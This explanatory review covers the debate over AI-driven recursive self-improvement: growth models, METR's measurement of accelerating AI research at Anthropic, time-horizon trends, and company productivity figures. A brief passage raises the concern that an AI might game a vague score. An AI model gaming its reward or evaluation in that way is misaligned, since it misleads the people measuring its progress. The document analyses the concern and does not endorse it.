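Past growth may not continue, however, because the possible improvements on some problems may run out. Forethought also cites a study of algorithms in general, which found that close to half of algorithm classes had essentially no efficiency gains on large problems over several decades.

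*the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the evidence for a ratio above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data is weak and the models may have the wrong form. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a more detailed model that separates capability from efficiency. More capable AI can take over a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI can do more of the tasks it has already taken over with the same computing power. In this model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and gains in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

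From recent data, Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is "on the knife-edge". An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. That figure depends on Tadepalli's chosen input ranges, and uncertainty about efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Better measurements could therefore raise or lower the estimate considerably.

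### Whether computing power limits experiments

AI companies have increased both their research staff and the computing power available for experiments. If the added computing power caused some of the past progress, estimates based only on the number of researchers will be too high.

The two invented cases can illustrate the problem. Suppose that progress depends on computing power for experiments, *C*, as well as on research effort:

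growth rate of *A* = *L*^0.35 × *C*^0.25 × *A*^(−0.5)

When *L* and *C* grow at the same rate, their exponents add up to 0.6, which looks like the case in which growth speeds up. If AI then takes over the research while *C* stays fixed, only the exponent on *L*, 0.35, still contributes, and growth slows down. Historical data in which staff and computing grew together could not distinguish the two cases.

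Forethought responds that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. If a new training method needs half the computing power, they can run twice as many. If *C* in effect grew as fast as *A*, the full 0.6 would apply again. Forethought similarly argues that training runs, which can take months for each new generation of AI, could become shorter as software improves.

Experiments that use less compute help only if small models are a good guide to large ones. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss methods that work well only at large scale. Their examples include the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and mixture of experts (in which only part of a model works on each input). Researchers limited to small experiments might have rejected both. Experiments on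 such methods can't shrink as software improves, because smaller versions would give the wrong answer.

Yudkowsky took a middle position in 2017. He guessed that 1,000 times as much computing power would speed up AI progress by a factor of five at most, while researchers who worked 1,000 times faster would speed it up by a factor of 50. If progress follows a power law, these guesses correspond to exponents of at most 0.23 for computing power and about 0.57 for researcher speed.

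Instead of relying on such guesses, an experimenter could give similar research teams different computing budgets and compare their progress. Forethought notes that AI companies hold much of the data that would settle these questions, and argues for making it public.

### Delays and a finite supply of improvements

The growth model assumes that every improvement immediately helps to find the next one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds a delay and replaces the ratio λ/β with a more general threshold:

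*R* = χ × *a* / σ

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing reduced the effect, χ is the share of this effect (between 0 and 1) that survives testing and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, a small gain leads to larger ones in later rounds of development, much as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. In the simple growth model, *a* is λ, σ is β and χ is 1, so *R* is λ/β.

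The delay, τ, is the time between a gain in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity. It limits how fast a lead can grow, even if the research itself takes no time. The maximum rate is ln(*R*)/τ, so with *R* at 1.2 and a delay of six months, an extra gain would take at least 1.9 years to double. Faster thinking therefore helps only up to a point unless companies also shorten the time between one system and its successor.

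Burtsev also considers a field with a finite supply of improvements. As AI approaches the limit, σ rises and *R* eventually falls below 1, which ends the explosion. A new approach to building AI could then move the limit and start another explosion.

To show how these forces interact, Burtsev calculated when AI would reach AGI and superintelligence, defined as 50% and 80% of the way to the limit. The calculation assumed that AGI would take 24 years without feedback, a figure chosen to match expert surveys.

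| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose the values of *a* for illustration, and nobody has yet measured *a*, so these figures are not forecasts. But the table shows that superintelligence can arrive much earlier without a dramatic explosion. With *a* at 0.5, *R* never reaches 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier. With *a* at 3, *R* peaks at only about 1.06 and drops below 1 well before AGI, but superintelligence arrives 71 years earlier. A benchmark curve might reveal little of this at first, since Burtsev finds that a system that has just crossed the threshold can look like one that is merely progressing fast.

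### Three positions from November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Besides signs of acceleration inside AI companies, his main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI struggled with high-school competitions. It has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours.

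The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI could prove theorems but gave little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replied that AI research needs those abilities less, because mathematicians want to understand, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work. Persistence and wide knowledge of existing ideas can be enough to find such methods. In Patel's view, the transformer was an example, because researchers already had its main ingredient, a technique called attention, before the design appeared in 2017.

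A commenter, Cindy Wu, raised the harder problem that somebody has to turn a vague goal into a score that a system can't game. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) answers that AI research already has good measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters a new video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

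These measures are harder to game than a language model's rating of an essay. But checking a proof is quick and gives a certain answer, while testing a training method may take a large experiment with noisy results. AI's success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that it can search for solutions, but weaker evidence that it can do so when each attempt takes a lot of time and compute.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they report that they had the strongest available agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

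The rejected papers are direct evidence against the idea that AI can already do all of a scientist's job. They are weaker evidence against Patel's argument that a company can speed up its research without AI that writes good papers. Deciding between the two views would require knowing how much of the progress at AI companies comes from solving well-defined problems and how much comes from choosing which problems to work on.

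Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organizations will limit how fast AI changes society. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise compared AI to electricity and the internet. The limits include clinical trials, which new drugs still need however quickly AI designs them. But slow trials would not prevent an AI from improving its own software, so this argument is compatible with Patel's forecast for AI research, though not with the idea that the rest of the world would change at the same speed.

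Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Patel more directly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion Patel hosted, Erdil put the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10% to 20%. Erdil uses the term for a feedback loop that runs on fixed computing power with little new real-world data, continues through many orders of magnitude, and produces roughly ten years of progress in six months. Erdil considers the evidence too weak for a higher figure and expects full automation around 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%.

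Erdil's definition requires progress to become 20 times faster, which is far more than λ just exceeding β. In the growth model with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the loop alone would reach that speed only after software had improved ten-trillion-fold. A large jump when AI takes over the research could get there much sooner. Erdil's 10% to 20% and Tadepalli's 49% are therefore estimates for different events, since Tadepalli's includes much slower explosions and has no deadline.

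Another dispute is whether progress depends on fresh data from the real world, which a loop inside a data center would run short of. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than model design did. The main improvements were better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without outside experts. This suggests a loop could make similar improvements itself, at least for text. There is less reason to expect this for skills that people have hardly written about.

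### Facts and definitions

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Progress can involve both Hanson's many contributors and Yudkowsky's rapid growth, as Burtsev shows with a model of several laboratories that learn from one another. If *R* is 0.7 in each of two laboratories, neither can sustain an explosion alone. But if each also gets a contribution of 0.4 from the other's advances, *R* for the pair is 1.1, which is enough to sustain one. In Burtsev's illustrations, laboratories that shared freely went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years and closed ones took 6.1 years, although the open group put in less effort. Such progress would resemble science in its organization but not in its speed, and whether to call it "science-like" is a choice of words.

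How quickly improvement gets harder, and whether AI gets better at research fast enough to compensate, are empirical questions. In small loops, comparing earlier and later versions of the improver from the same starting point measures how much better it has become. Giving one fixed improver successively better systems to work on would measure how much harder the work has become.

MetaRSI provides a little evidence both that an improver can get better and that returns diminish. Its updated improver beat the original from the same start, but the gains still shrank from term to term, so the improver did not get better fast enough to keep up with the growing difficulty. Chollet would expect this pattern, although benchmark scores can also level off just because they are approaching their maximum.

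## Evidence from companies that build AI with AI

Tan and colleagues could give MetaRSI's two improvers identical copies of one system, but nobody can run that comparison at a company that uses its own models to develop the next ones. The improver there consists of researchers, models and many computers, all of which change from month to month. Nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without its models, either.

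Company records have no control for comparison, and outsiders can rarely check the data. But they cover work on a larger scale than any experiment has. Most experiments run loops for hours or days to revise a harness or train a small model. The companies train some of the strongest models and lose money if a change that looked good turns out to be useless. Their rate of progress also reflects obstacles that don't arise in small loops, such as training runs that take months.

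### METR's measurement of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of such a company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing roughly the work of two or three full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied the company's records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

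METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The data included unreleased Anthropic models. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the date when most employees got access to an unreleased model serves as its release date, which puts it on the same timeline as the public models.

METR then compared the trend since October 2025 with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025, and found that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026), who replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The earlier trend would then be about 15 points a year, so the last year's gains would once have taken almost two. The result depends on the analysis:

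| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range over alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The comparison is also uncertain because a point on the index has no natural size. "Twice as fast" assumes that a point near the top represents as much progress as one further down. Few benchmarks are still hard enough to test that assumption, and METR notes that Anthropic's are increasingly saturated.

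METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the causes add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR has said publicly that it is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and that it believes factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. But Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

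Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot examine the analysis behind that finding.

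METR also reports that AI working without people cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. The assessment is therefore evidence about researchers working with AI, not about AI improving itself on its own.

### Objections and replies

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tech Policy Press magazine), objects that the benchmarks contain problems whose answers a program can check. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers to such problems, so a rising score may show only that this training works. Self-improvement would also require a model to choose good questions and recognize when an approach has failed. Salvaggio cites a study in which agents received the research questions of unpublished papers, had to design and run their own experiments, and kept following approaches that had clearly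 failed.

METR had already limited its estimate to "well-specified tasks" and called the link to wider ability uncertain. Salvaggio's point is a good reason not to extend the estimate to open-ended research, but it doesn't undermine the estimate. The same is true of his argument that many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas. That convergence would hold back a self-improvement loop running without people much more than a company whose researchers choose the directions.

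Salvaggio also points out that the assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic went public, and describes it as commissioned by the company. According to the Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic invited METR, which accepts no payment for its work. But METR depends on AI companies for access. It disclosed that criticizing redactions could affect its future access, and that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it.

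Another objection is that coding agents may not have caused the acceleration. Commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's progress became about twice as fast in late 2025, but the industry's leading models are not improving at four times the original rate. Each company has had one doubling, so Anthropic's may have come from the same training methods, adopted later.

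Findings from Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, support part of this account. Epoch found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently driven by reasoning models and concentrated in programming and mathematics.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone were compatible with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the newer unreleased models are not. Dprkay finds that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits well. Neither point rules out nostalgebraist's explanation, in which better training methods also produce a lasting increase in the rate of progress. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep speeding up as the assistants improve, whereas a change of training method could raise the rate once and leave it there.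 The redacted evidence may already favor one of these explanations.

### From faster progress to a stronger loop

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra explains why with a rough calculation. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms, and AI assistance mainly speeds up the second. Suppose that algorithms used to supply a share *s* of progress and that compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, algorithmic progress must become

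1 + 1/*s*

times as fast. That is 3 times if algorithms supplied half of past progress and 2.5 times if they supplied two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a model where the two matter equally and progress grows with the square root of each, making progress two to three times faster with the same computing power takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Each step depends on an assumption that companies could test with their own data but outsiders cannot.

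A tenfold speed-up of researchers would be a large effect, but it would not establish compounding. METR compared two trends, and a steady trend would not be compounding even if it were twice as steep as the earlier one. Anthropic's costs were not constant either. METR found that growth in training compute did not accelerate, not that it stopped.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He considers the assessment strong evidence for the first step. On the second, he argues that a doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power prevents any large gain from extra labor, but that such a shortage could still appear later. He therefore greatly revised his estimate of how soon AI will automate AI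 research, but only moderately revised his estimate of how likely an intelligence explosion would be afterwards.

Davidson also points out that doubts about the first step strengthen the case for the third, because if AI assistance did not cause the faster progress, ordinary research effort must have produced more progress than expected.

### Tasks that are running out

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of public models that avoids the problem of redactions. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new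 and harder tasks with checkable answers.

Time horizons measure performance on tasks that resemble the work AI research requires. This makes them more relevant than most benchmarks, but a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as good at improving an AI system.

The same growth makes the measurement harder to repeat, because METR needs people to do each task to find out how long it takes. If two people each attempted 50 tasks of 27 hours, they would need 2,700 hours of expert work in total. If time horizons grew tenfold in a year, a similar set for the next year's models would take 27,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an earlier sign of this problem. METR could only put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure.

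Comparing models with people is also becoming less informative, because models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. Longer tasks of the same kind would not solve this, so METR added tasks that require judgment and can't be scored by a program.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that models did poorly. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when they designed new evaluations of AI, METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. The second result matters for closed loops because a system without people would have to design its own tests once the old ones became too easy. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so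 this failure may be temporary.

### Code, hours and opinions

Companies also publish simpler measures of how much AI contributes to their work. In May 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software.

That share alone is compatible with almost any change in output. If people write as much code as before and AI adds the rest, total output is five times as large. If total output is unchanged, AI is writing four-fifths of the code that people used to write. The researchers might then have more time for other work, or they might spend that time checking the AI's code.

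The amount of code is somewhat more informative. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, in a note for METR that some colleagues disagree with. The conclusion depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be.

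A simple model shows how much else it depends on. Let research output be

code^*s* × other work^(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the importance of code. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output doubles if *s* is one-third. It rises by a factor of 2.8 if *s* is one-half, but only 1.5 if *s* is one-fifth.

Evidence from the wider software industry suggests caution. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A company would therefore have reported up to 2.8 times its old output if it counted code, but only 1.3 times if it counted finished products. These figures correspond to an *s* of about one-quarter, at which eight times the code would mean about 1.7 times the output. AI research may well differ from ordinary software development, so this is not an estimate for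 Anthropic, but it shows that code can increase greatly while results less than double.

OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between activity and results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's research division was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That ratio measures how long the agents run, not what they discover, as Popular AI (2026) stresses in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such measures, and says people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

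A second OpenAI post, *The jagged frontier*, from 18 November, adds measures of experiments and model capability. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) infers from the post's graphs that researchers' use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July and the amount of code perhaps eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. Grendel1209 treats this as evidence against METR's estimate, arguing that OpenAI has models nearly as good as Anthropic's and should be seeing a similar acceleration.

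The number of experiments is a poor test of that, though, because computing power limits how many a company can run, and an agent that helps researchers choose better experiments would speed up progress without raising the number. The flat line does suggest that most of the extra code did not lead to more experiments.

OpenAI also tested its agents on research work. They completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A single average would hide this difference, and the weakest skill could delay the rest of the work.

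Researchers' own estimates of their speed-up vary even more. Respondents to METR's May 2026 survey reported that AI made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The two can differ because finishing a minor job in a third of the time does not triple the value of a week's work. Anthropic's staff gave a figure of about 4 for Mythos in a company survey, and later said informally that the newest internal models had sped them up by a factor of about 12.

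That last figure is close to Cotra's calculation of about 10, but the surveys are so unreliable that the agreement adds little support. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and criticized its small sample, framing and coarse response options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative response.

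Randomized trials provide the control that surveys lack. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). In February 2026, METR estimated from a later trial that some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. The intervals for both later estimates include no effect. METR believes the true speed-up could be much higher, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain may have been missing from the trial. As people come to depend on AI, it gets harder to find a representative sample willing to work without it.

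### When AI improves its own training

More direct evidence comes from a measured improvement that a model made to the system that trains it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind had it optimize a kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

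Unlike a share of code, a reduction in training time is something the company needs, and the company can confirm it by timing the training run. Speeding up one part of training can have little effect on the total. A 23% increase in the kernel's speed cuts its running time by about 19%. Since total training time fell by only 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it, and even an infinitely fast kernel could not have saved more than that. If each generation cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 generations.

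Cheaper training also does not make the next Gemini better at improving AI systems unless Google uses the savings to make it more capable. Google could test whether a later Gemini makes AlphaEvolve better at this work by running AlphaEvolve with the earlier and later models from the same starting point and comparing the results.

### Routine development or self-improvement

Companies have long used their software to build more software, so using AI to develop AI is not by itself a self-improvement loop. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, distinguishes routine AI development from "true recursive self-improvement" and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

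Asking about the configuration means asking how the parts of the process connect, which the share of code written by a model doesn't measure. A model could write 80% of a company's code while working only on the billing system, whereas one that writes far less might choose the training data for its successor, which then chooses the data for the next model. Only the second case is a self-improvement loop, whether or not the loop is closed.

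Anthropic's safety policy uses a threshold based on speed. As Cotra summarizes it, the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. A company could cross this threshold even if people approve every change, while an AI system that improves itself slowly without human approval might never cross it.

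Anthropic wrote in a public document in August that the acceleration had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra believes it has already met.

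The speed condition is easier to check than the condition about its cause, because checking the cause requires a comparison that Anthropic's records do not contain. The company could make that comparison by giving some research teams an older model and similar teams a newer one, with the same starting code and computing budget, then comparing the models the teams produce.
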